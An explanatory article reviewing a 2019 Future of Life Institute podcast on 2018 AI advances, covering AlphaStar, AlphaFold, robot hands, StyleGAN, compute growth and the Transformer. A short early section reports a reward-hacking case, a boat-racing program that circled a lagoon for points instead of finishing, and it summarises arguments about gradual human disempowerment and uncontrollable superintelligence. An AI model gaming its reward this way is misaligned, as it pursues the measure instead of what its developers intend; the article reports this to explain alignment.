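# The Future of Life Institute podcast's review of AI in 2018, with David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy

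## The episode, its speakers and what counts as a breakthrough

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Breakthroughs and Challenges in 2018 with David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy* (2019) is a podcast episode in which two artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers look back on a year of work in AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change, released the 63-minute episode on 31 January 2019. The host was Ariel Conn, who had presented the monthly podcast since July 2016, according to the institute's *FLI June 2018 Newsletter* (2018).

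FLI's archive, *Our content*, dates the episode six days after an interview with Baobao Zhang on what Americans think of AI. Kumar (2019) told subscribers about it on 7 February in *FLI January, 2019 Newsletter*, which led with a conference on "Beneficial AGI" that FLI had just held in Puerto Rico. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work a person can. FLI was therefore considering systems well beyond those of 2018, although nearly everything the episode set out to discuss already existed.

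In the show notes, the Future of Life Institute listed nine topics and eight publications. The topics include the DeepMind systems AlphaStar and AlphaFold, robot dexterity, image generation, deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered media that falsely shows a person saying or doing something), Google's telephone assistant Duplex, and the European Union's data protection regulation. The publications have a different emphasis, with three proposing ways to make AI systems safe and three concerning training on a very large scale. The other two describe a system design that produces images of faces and the Transformer, a design for processing text that later became the basis of most language models. None of the publications covers AlphaStar or AlphaFold, partly because DeepMind had not yet published a full paper on either.

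FLI mostly described the guests' views jointly. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, gives a fuller account of who thought what. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, sent it out in early 2019. His summary is short, and he disagreed with the guests on several points, so they may have held views that it leaves out.

### FLI's January reviews

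FLI had also reviewed the previous two years in AI. For the 2016 review, *AI Breakthroughs with Ian Goodfellow and Richard Mallah*, Conn (2017) spoke to Mallah, FLI's director of AI projects, and Goodfellow, who invented the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks in which one makes fake data and the other tries to tell it from real data. Conn said in the introduction that FLI followed the field's "big breakthroughs" each year. Mallah returned in January 2018 with Chelsea Finn of Berkeley for the Future of Life Institute's *Top AI Breakthroughs and Challenges of 2017* (2018). They discussed the game-playing program AlphaZero, progress in meta-learning (training a system so that it picks up new tasks quickly), AI's role in fake news, and the difficulty of making machine learning fair.

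The review did not keep strictly to 2018. AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, came up again because DeepMind had released a preliminary paper in December 2017 and the journal version a year later. DeepMind did not show AlphaStar to the public until 24 January 2019, a week before the episode came out.

FLI's tone also changed. It had introduced the 2017 review as "another year of big breakthroughs and big challenges". For the 2018 review, FLI kept "breakthroughs" in the title, but in the show notes it put the word in quotation marks and promised a discussion of why it can mislead.

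### The two guests

In January 2019 David Krueger was a doctoral candidate at Mila, a machine learning laboratory at the University of Montreal, working on deep learning and AI safety. He had also worked with the safety teams at DeepMind and at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre studying long-run risks, and had volunteered for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Roman Yampolskiy was a professor at the University of Louisville and had recently published the book *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*. He had been a guest on FLI's separate AI Alignment Podcast in July 2018.

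Both have since argued that AI could end very badly for humanity, but for different reasons. In *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023), a talk to other safety researchers, Krueger said the problem is not purely technical. He argued that safety is expensive, partly because keeping a person involved in a system's decisions will become harder and costlier. He also called safety a common good, since a company that pays to lower the risk of human extinction gets only a small share of the benefit and so will tend to spend too little. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Krueger wrote with Jan Kulveit and others, goes further, arguing that people could lose their influence without any sudden takeover by machines, because economies, governments and cultures come to need human participation less and less.

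Yampolskiy's objection is more basic. He said in an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Superintelligence and Consciousness* (2021) that people could not control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and he argued this at length in his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. Laws and treaties might solve much of the problem if Krueger is right about incentives, but if Yampolskiy is right, they would help mainly by stopping anyone from building such a system.

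### Neural networks, reinforcement learning and alignment

Almost every system the guests discussed is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. The network learns to recognise a cat, for example, through training rather than from rules that someone has written out. During training it receives a picture and produces an answer, and a formula expresses the size of its mistake as a single number. A procedure then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each adjustable number would have made the mistake smaller, and shifts them all a little in the better direction. After millions of repetitions the answers are usually good, even for pictures that were not used in training. This method is called "deep learning" when the network has many layers of calculation. Researchers call the calculation "compute", and training requires more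 of it as the network and the amount of data grow.

Labelled examples are not always available. In a long video game, no one can say what the correct move is at each moment, though it is easy to see who won. Reinforcement learning handles these cases by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, perhaps plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. Training then makes the actions that tended to precede high rewards more likely. The method needs an enormous number of attempts, which is one reason researchers have often tried it on games and in simulations, where attempts need few resources and failures are harmless.

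It also poses a safety problem, because a program can earn a high reward without doing what its developer wants. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program they had trained on a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players did. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, rather than whatever the reward measures. The failure in the boat race is easy to spot, but the safety proposals of 2018 were for tasks in which people cannot easily check the result.

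### Three meanings of "breakthrough"

According to the show notes, talking about breakthroughs can be misleading, and there may have been more progress in 2018 than there seemed to be. Whether either claim is true depends on what counts as a breakthrough. People use the word for at least three things: a result that surprised observers at the time, a result well above the existing trend, and a result that greatly influenced later work.

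How surprising a result is depends as much on the observer as on the result. For example, among the year's game-playing systems, OpenAI Five, a set of networks that played the team battle game Dota 2, was much better than Shah had expected. AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, would have been a similar surprise if Shah had not already seen OpenAI Five.

Identifying a jump above the trend requires a measure and a record of earlier scores. Such jumps and surprise do not always occur together. Suppose a score doubles every year, going from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. The last step adds 8 points, more than all the previous steps combined, so someone who expected another gain of 4 will be surprised even though 16 is exactly on the trend. Many AI results have no usable trend for comparison. AlphaFold is an exception because it entered a protein structure prediction contest that had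 scored entrants every two years since 1994.

Influence can only be judged later, and it may follow a quiet start. The Transformer paper came out in June 2017, mainly as a contribution to machine translation. FLI did not name it among the subjects when introducing its review of that year, but it was on the reading list for the 2018 review, and it is hard to think of a paper from the period with greater consequences. AlphaZero attracted far more attention at first, and its influence has also lasted. Google DeepMind (2026) credits AlphaZero and AlphaGo, its earlier Go program, with some of the techniques in its latest Gemini models. The company has reason to trace its current products back to its famous ones, and "some of the techniques" is vague, but the claim is at least about the right kind of influence, the use of a board-game method elsewhere.

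The word "breakthrough" is easier to apply in pure mathematics and theoretical computer science, where researchers often agree in advance on which questions are open. *Complexity Year in Review 2018* (2018), a post on the theory-of-computation blog Computational Complexity, named a proof by Ran Raz and Avishay Tal its result of the year because it settled one of the original questions about the power of quantum computers. AI had some agreed targets in 2018, such as beating professionals at a given game, but a method can meet a target like that and be of no use for anything else.

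### Fading surprise and hidden progress

According to Shah, Yampolskiy thought that results like AlphaZero, AlphaStar and AlphaFold now arrived so often that a new one no longer seemed as impressive. The same Computational Complexity post similarly noted that the blog had written of the "magical breakthroughs" of machine learning a year earlier, and said that in 2018 the field had moved beyond the magic and become established.

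If Yampolskiy was right, the two claims in the show notes are connected. Surprise depends on how far a result differs from what people expected. A run of strong results raises expectations, so later results are less surprising even if they are as large or larger. Anyone who measures a year by its surprises will then underestimate progress when it is fast.

Krueger's comments suggest that the response may also have been muted because some of the celebrated results were weaker than they looked. He was less impressed by the work on Dota and StarCraft, partly because the systems could do things no human player can. The Dota system could react extremely fast, and the StarCraft system could take a great many actions per minute. He also thought that neither project had produced a clear general insight, as AlphaZero had. He therefore accepted that the results were surprising but doubted their influence.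 Shah thought that the superhuman reflexes barely diminished the achievement.

FLI's notes list media coverage of AI research as a topic of the conversation, alongside the warning about breakthroughs. A match against professionals has a date, a winner and something to film, whereas a training method that becomes steadily cheaper has none of these, and arguably that alone would tilt coverage towards demonstrations. Headlines can also drop the conditions on a result. Computational Complexity celebrated the Raz and Tal proof but told readers to ignore the "hyperbolic title" of an article about it in the science magazine *Quanta*. The headline had announced a problem that only quantum computers would ever solve, but the proof concerned computers that can consult an imaginary black box, called an oracle.

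Someone could claim that any year had hidden progress, and nothing known at the time could refute it, because hidden progress has by definition not yet shown itself. The claim becomes testable once someone names specific advances. Krueger pointed to algorithms that researchers had designed to scale up and then run with huge amounts of compute. Shah broadly accepted the guests' list of advances but would have added language processing, and named BERT, a Transformer-based language model that Google had released in October 2018.

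## Game playing, protein structure and robot hands

### How AlphaStar learned to play

Of the advances on the guests' lists, DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar caused the most argument at the time. In the game, each player gathers resources, builds a base and raises an army to destroy the opponent's. Neither player can see what the other is doing without sending units to look. Both act simultaneously in real time, so a player has to run an economy while steering individual units in battle. The announcement post, *AlphaStar* (2019), puts the number of possible actions at any moment at about 10^26. A program takes thousands of actions before it receives a win or loss.

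A program that starts by acting at random is very unlikely to find a long sequence of sensible moves, so DeepMind first trained a neural network on records of human games to predict what the player would do next. This program already beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95 per cent of the time.

Reinforcement learning came next. Self-play, AlphaZero's method, can cycle through the same strategies in StarCraft, because many of them beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that favours rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, without getting better overall. DeepMind therefore set up a league that kept frozen copies of earlier versions as opponents, so that a new version had to keep beating old strategies as well as recent ones. DeepMind also gave the competitors different aims, such as beating one particular rival or building more of a certain unit.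 Quick, risky attacks did well early in the league but faded as training went on. During the league's 14 days, a single competitor could play the equivalent of 200 years of StarCraft.

On 12 December 2018 AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch, a professional who plays as "TLO", 5–0. A week later it beat Grzegorz Komincz, or "MaNa", a stronger player, by the same score. DeepMind kept both results secret until its broadcast on 24 January, during which Komincz won a live game against a newer version of AlphaStar.

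The games took place under narrow conditions. They all used the same map, and both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three "races", which was not Wünsch's usual choice. According to *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), an analysis for the forecasting research group AI Impacts, the two men also faced eleven different agents in eleven games. Neither could be sure that a weakness he found in one game would be there in the next.

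### Did speed decide the matches?

Krueger's complaint about AlphaStar's speed was common, and DeepMind had tried to forestall it. AlphaStar averaged about 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for Komincz and 678 for Wünsch, and its reaction time averaged 350 milliseconds. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking.

Average rates don't show what matters here, though. Korzekwa found that in AlphaStar's second game against Komincz, Komincz had the higher five-second peak, at a rate of 615 actions per minute to AlphaStar's 495. But he reached it early in the game by flicking between groups of units without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game, and nearly all of its actions there needed exact timing.

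Korzekwa then compared bursts during combat only. In 15 games between professionals, these bursts usually ran at 200 to 350 actions per minute, and none was clearly above 450. In every game that AlphaStar won against Komincz, it had a combat burst of nearly 500 or more. Korzekwa sorted combat from other activity by eye and does not claim to be an expert player, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind acknowledged in a clarification that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

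The second complaint was that the AlphaStar that won the ten games received information about every visible unit on the map at once, whereas a human player sees one part of the map at a time and has to move a "camera" to look elsewhere. DeepMind replied that a version with a camera had become almost as strong on its internal rankings. Those rankings came from games against other versions of AlphaStar, and Komincz beat a camera version in the live game. His win is inconclusive too, because that version had trained for only seven days. Agents with about that much training had lost 94 per cent of their games against the ones that beat Komincz in December.

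AlphaStar's speed is also hard to separate from its strategy. Irpan (2019), a Google robotics researcher, pointed out that AlphaStar relied heavily on Stalkers, which opponents normally defeat by building Immortals. AlphaStar controlled its Stalkers exceptionally well, which let it overcome this weakness and win early. A strategy that worked for AlphaStar might therefore be a bad one for a person.

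Speed alone does not explain AlphaStar's success. For years, programs had issued thousands of actions per minute and controlled dozens of units individually in ways no human could, but none had beaten a professional. AlphaStar must have had a good deal that they lacked, even if it also needed its speed to beat Komincz.

The ten wins are good evidence of superhuman performance under the conditions of the match. A win by non-human means still counts when the question is what a system can do, and anyone competing against it in earnest would have little reason to care how it won. But the wins are poor evidence of superhuman strategy, which depends on planning and judgment, since computers were already faster than people.

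### The restricted version

DeepMind's next version of AlphaStar addressed many of the complaints. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that used a camera view, played all three races and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. That limit equals 264 actions a minute, though the game's own counter can record one of these as up to three. When playing Protoss, AlphaStar averaged 187 effective actions per minute against 165 for human players, but its peak was 587 against 1,814 for the humans.

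The league had changed too. Its main agents tried to beat everyone, while "exploiters" tried only to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. A second DeepMind post, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), compares the exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws. The main agents also met difficult opponents more often. If an agent won a fraction x of its games against an earlier version, the chance of drawing that version was proportional to (1 − x)^p, where the developers choose p. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beat half the time would come up 25 times as often as one it beat nine times in ten, and one it always beat would never come up.

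Vinyals and colleagues measured what each part of AlphaStar contributed by training smaller versions without it and giving them Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The full method for using human games gave a rating of 1,540. Imitation alone gave 936, and reinforcement learning with no human games gave 149. Imitation followed by unconstrained reinforcement learning reached only 1,020. Most of the remaining gain came from penalising the program throughout training for drifting away from human play. AlphaStar therefore depended heavily on human games, which AlphaZero did not use at all. This gives some support to Krueger's view that the project lacked a general insight as clear as AlphaZero's.

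The same experiments tested the effect of speed. Halving the limit on actions barely changed the program's rating, which went from 1,540 to 1,536, but cutting the limit to a tenth reduced the rating to 1,145. Removing the limit also made the program worse, with a rating of 1,392. The researchers suggested that agents without a limit may spend their training refining their control of units instead of learning a wider range of strategies. The result shows that the later system did not need extreme speed. It is weaker evidence about the matches of December 2018, because the opponents in the test were other programs, which do not tire or lose track of a battle as people do.

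In the summer of 2019 AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's European servers against people who had agreed to take part. It won 61 of its last 90 games, with 25 wins out of 30 as Protoss and 18 out of 30 as each of the other two races. This placed it above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 ranked players and gave it the top rank, Grandmaster, with all three races. The anonymity was imperfect, and Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that DeepMind began switching accounts after players noticed three that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period.

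Wünsch said the restricted AlphaStar felt fair to play against, but he was not an independent judge, since he had helped set the limits and was a co-author of the paper. Komincz, who was not a co-author, also thought the new limits made for compelling games, though he said he could still spot weaknesses. The researchers acknowledged that their test did not measure how AlphaStar would fare against someone who could play it repeatedly to look for flaws.

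David Churchill, who runs a StarCraft competition for AI programs and reviewed the paper, was blunter, telling Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II* that beating professionals at AlphaStar's level was like "beating benchwarmers in the NBA". He added that AlphaStar needed retraining for each new map, whereas people adapt quickly. The test illustrates the problem, because the game's publisher changed the official maps a few weeks beforehand and DeepMind used only the four that carried over.

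The program had beaten one of the world's ten best Protoss players 5–0, but it fell short of the best players once it had human-like limits. Its earlier speed and full view of the map probably explain part of the difference. The later version also had to handle three races and several maps, which may also have contributed.

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, learned mainly through self-play and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. Vinyals and colleagues noted that it won with a restricted choice of characters, some simplified rules and hand-written code for parts of the game.

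Researchers still use StarCraft II as a test, now often for language models. In *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025), language models played against one another and against the game's built-in opponents. They had to choose detailed actions as well as the broad plan. In earlier work with language models, prewritten scripts had carried out the plan.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold was built to predict the structure of proteins, a problem that matters outside AI. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and that shape strongly affects what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment may take months or years. AlphaFold entered a contest called CASP, in which the organisers give each team the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public and then compare the predictions with the experimental results.

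The 2018 version of AlphaFold began by comparing a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other organisms. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, because they must still fit together. Pairs that change together are therefore probably close. Many earlier programs used this clue to predict only whether two amino acids were in contact. AlphaFold's neural network estimated how far apart they were, giving a probability for each of many possible distances. Distances are more informative because knowing that two parts of the chain are moderately far apart also rules out many shapes.

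DeepMind then turned these estimates into a score for any proposed shape, with a lower score for a better fit. A procedure started from a rough shape and repeatedly made small changes to the angles of the chain that lowered the score. Neural networks learn in much the same way, but here the procedure adjusted the protein instead of the network. DeepMind repeated the process from many starting points and kept the best results.

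AlphaFold came first in the hardest part of the December 2018 contest, which covered proteins with no similar known structure to copy from. In their 2020 paper in *Nature*, Andrew Senior and colleagues at DeepMind reported accurate structures for 24 of the 43 protein sections in this category, against 14 for the next best method. AlphaFold did not produce accurate structures for the other 19, so the problem was still open in January 2019.

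For AlphaFold 2, DeepMind replaced the two-stage 2018 design with a network that produced the positions of the atoms directly. The network relied heavily on attention, the mechanism at the centre of the Transformer, to work out which parts of the protein affect one another. In the 2020 contest AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable with experimental results. By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all that scientists had catalogued. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

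Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. The other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington for the reverse task, designing new proteins. Researchers now combine prediction and design. A design program such as RFdiffusion, which Baker's laboratory introduced in 2022, proposes a shape, and another program finds a sequence that might fold into it. Researchers often then run AlphaFold on the sequence to discard unpromising designs before making any in the laboratory.

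### QT-Opt and Dactyl

The Future of Life Institute singled out two projects in robot dexterity, Google's QT-Opt and OpenAI's Dactyl. Both used reinforcement learning, which is hard to use with robots because it needs so many attempts. Real robots are slow and wear out, while simulated ones are fast but behave differently from real ones. Google trained QT-Opt on real robots, and OpenAI trained Dactyl in simulation.

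For QT-Opt, seven robot arms with two-fingered grippers spent about 800 hours over four months picking objects out of bins, making 580,000 attempts. Dmitry Kalashnikov, Irpan and their colleagues used these attempts to train a network that takes in a camera image and a possible arm movement, and estimates how likely the arm is to end up holding something. To choose a movement, the system scores a batch of random candidates, generates more that resemble the best ones, and carries out the one with the highest score. It then takes a new picture and repeats the process, which lets it recover when an object slips. It also learned to push objects apart before grasping one.

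QT-Opt succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts to grasp objects it had not seen in training, compared with 78 per cent for Google's previous system. A network trained only on stored attempts had a success rate of 87 per cent. The rest of the improvement came from training on a further 28,000 grasps made by the latest version of the system.

Dactyl was a human-like robot hand that turned a block in its fingers until the block matched a target position. OpenAI trained it entirely in simulation, fitting the equivalent of about 100 years of practice into 50 hours on a large set of computers. No simulator gets friction, weight and motor behaviour exactly right, so OpenAI randomly varied these properties, along with the lighting and colours, between simulated attempts. A network that works on thousands of slightly different simulated hands has a good chance of working on the real one.

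The real hand made a median of 13 successful turns in a row when sensors tracked the block, and 11.5 when it relied on cameras. Without the random variation, the median was zero. If every turn were equally likely to succeed, a median run of 13 would mean a success rate of about 95 per cent per turn. That is close to QT-Opt's figure, though the hand's task was much more delicate and involved a single familiar object. In simulation the median run was 50, the most the test allowed, so the system still performed much worse on the real hand.

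OpenAI extended the method to a Rubik's Cube in October 2019. A conventional algorithm found the solution and the hand carried it out, but the hand completed only 20 per cent of the hardest scrambles. OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021, saying that progress was easier in fields with plentiful data.

Robotics groups have since borrowed from language models to make up for the shortage of data. Many now start with a network trained on text and images from the internet, then train it further on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence used this approach to train a robot to take laundry out of a dryer and fold it, a long task with objects that change shape. Its November 2025 system also learned from its own attempts on real robots, as QT-Opt had. The company reported that this more than doubled the rate at which the robots completed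 some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso.

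## General methods and the growth of computing power

The episode's remaining technical topics were general methods, which researchers can use for games, robots, pictures and text. They are directly relevant to Krueger's view that some of the year's important advances were algorithms designed to improve with more compute.

### Feature-wise transformations and image generation

A feature-wise transformation lets one input control how a network processes another. Inside a network, a picture becomes a set of features, numbers that record how strongly various patterns are present. The transformation multiplies each feature x by a number γ and adds a number β:

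new x = γx + β

A second network computes γ and β from the other input, such as a question about the picture. Suppose one part of a picture scores 4 for redness and 3 for roundness. The question "What colour is the ball?" might produce γ = 2 and β = 1 for redness, and γ = 0.5 and β = −1 for roundness. Multiplying each score by its γ and adding its β gives 9 for redness and 0.5 for roundness, so the later layers receive a strong signal about colour and a weak one about shape. A question about shape would produce values that reverse the emphasis. Real features seldom have such clear meanings, but they are adjusted in the same way.

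The method takes little computation because it needs only two numbers per feature, however large the picture is. In 2017 Ethan Perez and colleagues used it to answer questions about scenes of coloured blocks, and roughly halved the best previous error rate. In a 2018 article in the journal *Distill*, a group including several members of Krueger's laboratory, Mila, pointed out that researchers in different fields had arrived at much the same operation under several names.

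One of these fields was image generation. In December 2018 Tero Karras, Samuli Laine and Timo Aila of the chip company Nvidia published the style-based generator, now usually called StyleGAN. Earlier GANs fed a list of random numbers into the first layer of the generating network. StyleGAN starts every picture from the same fixed grid, and a separate network turns the random numbers into a "style", from which each layer gets its own γ and β. Before applying them, the layer rescales each feature to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one across the image, which removes the effect of the previous layer's style.

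Each layer therefore controls one scale of detail. The early, very low-resolution layers set the pose and the shape of the face, and the last layers mostly affect colour and fine texture. Taking the early styles from one face and the later styles from another gives the first person's pose with the second person's colouring. The design nearly halved a standard measure of the statistical difference between generated and real images, from 8.04 to 4.40, on a new collection of 70,000 face photographs.

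GANs lost their lead to diffusion models within about three years. To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to real pictures and teach a network to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Training is steadier than for a GAN because the network has a fixed target, whereas a GAN's two networks train against each other and both keep changing. GANs also tend to produce a narrower variety of images. In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI reported that diffusion models had overtaken the best GANs on the standard tests, though they were slower because each picture took many steps.

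The feature-wise transformation remained in use after the change to diffusion models. Dhariwal and Nichol used it to give their network the type of object to draw and the amount of noise remaining. In 2022, William Peebles and Saining Xie compared several ways of supplying this information to a diffusion model built on the Transformer, and a version of the transformation worked best. Later systems such as Stable Diffusion 3 kept it. Adversarial training is still used in a smaller role, for instance to train diffusion models to produce images in a few steps. Some recent image generators work more like language models and produce a picture piece by piece.

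AI-generated images have become much harder to recognise. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's findings on AI trends, reports that US adults identified images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71 per cent of the time, and images from models released since 2025 54 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing.

### Neuroevolution

Neuroevolution improves networks by mutation and selection. A program makes many copies of a network, randomly changes each copy's adjustable numbers or the layout of its connections, tests them all and builds the next generation from the best. The method can work when only a final score is available, but it gets little information from each test, whereas ordinary training calculates how to improve every number at once. In late 2017 Uber AI Labs showed that neuroevolution could still train networks with more than four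 million adjustable numbers to play Atari games. The lab's POET, which Clark covered in his newsletter, evolved increasingly difficult challenges alongside the programs that solved them. Neuroevolution has remained a minority method, though it has found new uses with language models. In 2025 Xin Qiu and colleagues used an evolutionary method to adjust models with billions of numbers, testing only 30 variants per generation, and got better results than reinforcement learning on a test of arithmetic reasoning. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, evolves computer code instead of networks, with a language model proposing the mutations.

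### OpenAI's measurement of compute

The episode's reading on scale began with OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which estimated how much computation was used to produce well-known AI results. It measured this in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 10^20 operations. For AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, OpenAI multiplied the number of graphics chips (two) by their speed, the training time (five and a half days) and an assumed efficiency of 33 per cent, which gave 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Counting the operations directly gave 0.0054, so the rougher method was accurate enough for these estimates.

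Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in October 2017, compute grew more than 300,000-fold. OpenAI first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months and later revised it to 3.4. Either figure means that compute grew roughly elevenfold a year. Under Moore's law, which OpenAI took as a doubling every two years, compute would have grown sevenfold over the whole period.

Computing power grew mainly because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them, though faster chips also contributed. Until 2014, most results came from one to eight chips. OpenAI thought the largest training runs of 2018 used hardware that had cost a few million dollars, which left plenty of room for growth. It acknowledged that cost would eventually end the trend, but thought it a mistake to be confident that this would happen soon.

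In *IMPALA*, another paper on the list, DeepMind divided reinforcement learning between "actors", which play the game and record what happens, and a "learner", which uses the records to improve the network. The actors do not wait for the learner, so their copies of the network are slightly out of date. IMPALA corrects for this by giving an action more weight if the current network is more likely to choose it than the old copy was. It limits this weight so that a few rare actions do not dominate. AlphaStar used the same correction, and some systems that train language models by reinforcement learning now divide the work similarly.

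The other paper, from Sony, describes training ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, in 224 seconds on 2,176 graphics chips. Each chip calculated changes to the network from its own batch of pictures, and the chips averaged these changes before the next step. With so many chips, the averaging can take longer than the calculation. Sony arranged the chips in a grid and combined the changes along rows and columns, which needs far fewer rounds of messages than passing them around one long ring.

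### Did the compute trend continue?

OpenAI's trend ended almost immediately. AlphaGo Zero used roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days by the post's calculation. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that was among the largest of its time, used 3,640 in 2020. Computing use had about doubled in 31 months, while the trend would have increased it more than 500-fold.

Growth since then has been fast, though well below the earlier rate. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. It has increased about 10,000-fold in total. The increase over the same period would have been about 1.2 million-fold at OpenAI's rate and about sevenfold at the Moore's law rate.

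The two series measure slightly different things. OpenAI chose famous results from any field, and the steep growth it found depended heavily on DeepMind's Go programs, which used exceptional amounts of computing power for their time. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues analysed a larger set of systems and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010. OpenAI's 2018 estimate of the growth rate was therefore probably too high even for the years it covered.

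Elevenfold annual growth in compute could not have lasted long. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. If that had been true since 2018, spending would have had to rise nearly eightfold a year to sustain such growth. Spending on hardware would have gone from $3 million in May 2018 to about $100 trillion by now, close to a year's output of the world economy. Training costs have actually risen about 3.5-fold a year.

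Even fivefold growth may be hard to sustain. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so the largest training runs must take a growing share of the chips or last longer. OpenAI's supply of computing power, measured by the electrical power it uses, has tripled each year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch nevertheless expects current trends to continue through 2030.

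OpenAI's broader conclusion, that developers would keep finding money for much larger training runs and that more compute would improve performance, has held up well. Its warning that important results do not always need much compute has also held up. OpenAI listed *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, as one such result at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, while AlphaGo Zero had used nearly 20,000 times as much.

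### How the Transformer works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. It must use the other tokens to interpret each one. In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", for example, it needs the rest of the sentence to tell that "it" refers to the trophy. The networks that dominated translation before 2017 read one token at a time and carried a summary forward, so they tended to lose information about distant words. They also had to finish each token before starting the next, so they could not take full advantage of modern chips' ability to do many calculations at once.

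The Transformer compares all the tokens directly, using attention. From each token it computes three lists of numbers: a query, which represents what the token is looking for; a key, which represents what it offers to others; and a value, which holds the information it will pass on. With the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, the formula is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

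The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of tokens, which is high when the query of one matches the key of the other. Longer keys tend to produce larger scores, and dividing by √d, where d is the length of each key, keeps the scores in a range where training works well. The softmax function then turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to one, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

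Suppose the scores between "it" and the words "trophy", "suitcase" and "fit" are 2, 1 and 0, ignoring the other words. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the same entry in the three words' value vectors is 10, 4 and 0, the new entry for "it" is about 7.6, closer to that of "trophy" than to the others. A Transformer runs several such calculations in parallel, so that one can capture grammar and another meaning, and repeats the process over many layers. Because the formula does not account for word order, the model adds information about each token's position.

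The Transformer's main drawback is that it must compare every token with every other, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many comparisons. But a chip can do these comparisons simultaneously, which made the design well suited to the growth in computing power. The Transformer set a new record for translation from English into German after three and a half days of training on eight chips.

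### From GPT to today's models

The Future of Life Institute named the Transformer paper in its show notes but neither of the two language models that made the most important use of it in 2018. The notes are only an outline, so the guests may have discussed the models anyway. A long discussion is unlikely, though, because Shah suggested that language processing belonged on the list.

OpenAI released the first of these models, GPT, in June 2018. It had 117 million adjustable numbers and learned to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books. This stage, called pretraining, needs no human labels because the text provides the right answers. OpenAI then trained the model briefly on labelled examples for specific tasks, and it beat the previous best results on nine of the twelve tested. Google's BERT followed in October. During pretraining, Google hid 15 per cent of the tokens and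 had the model predict them from the words on both sides. Using both sides helps with understanding a sentence, and BERT soon became the standard starting point for tasks such as classifying text and answering questions about a passage. It was poorly suited to generating text, because then only the preceding words are available.

GPT-2 appeared on 14 February 2019, two weeks after the episode. OpenAI had made it more than ten times larger than its predecessor and trained it on eight million web pages, but kept the same basic method. Surprisingly, GPT-2 could attempt tasks without training specific to them. Given an article followed by "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation that often introduces a summary, it would try to summarize the article. OpenAI withheld the full model until November, citing the risk of misuse.

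The purpose of pretraining changed because a model that can do a task simply by continuing a suitable piece of text should get better at many tasks as its predictions improve. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the prediction error of language models fell smoothly as compute increased, by about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase when model size and data grew in step. GPT-3, more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, followed that year and could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions.

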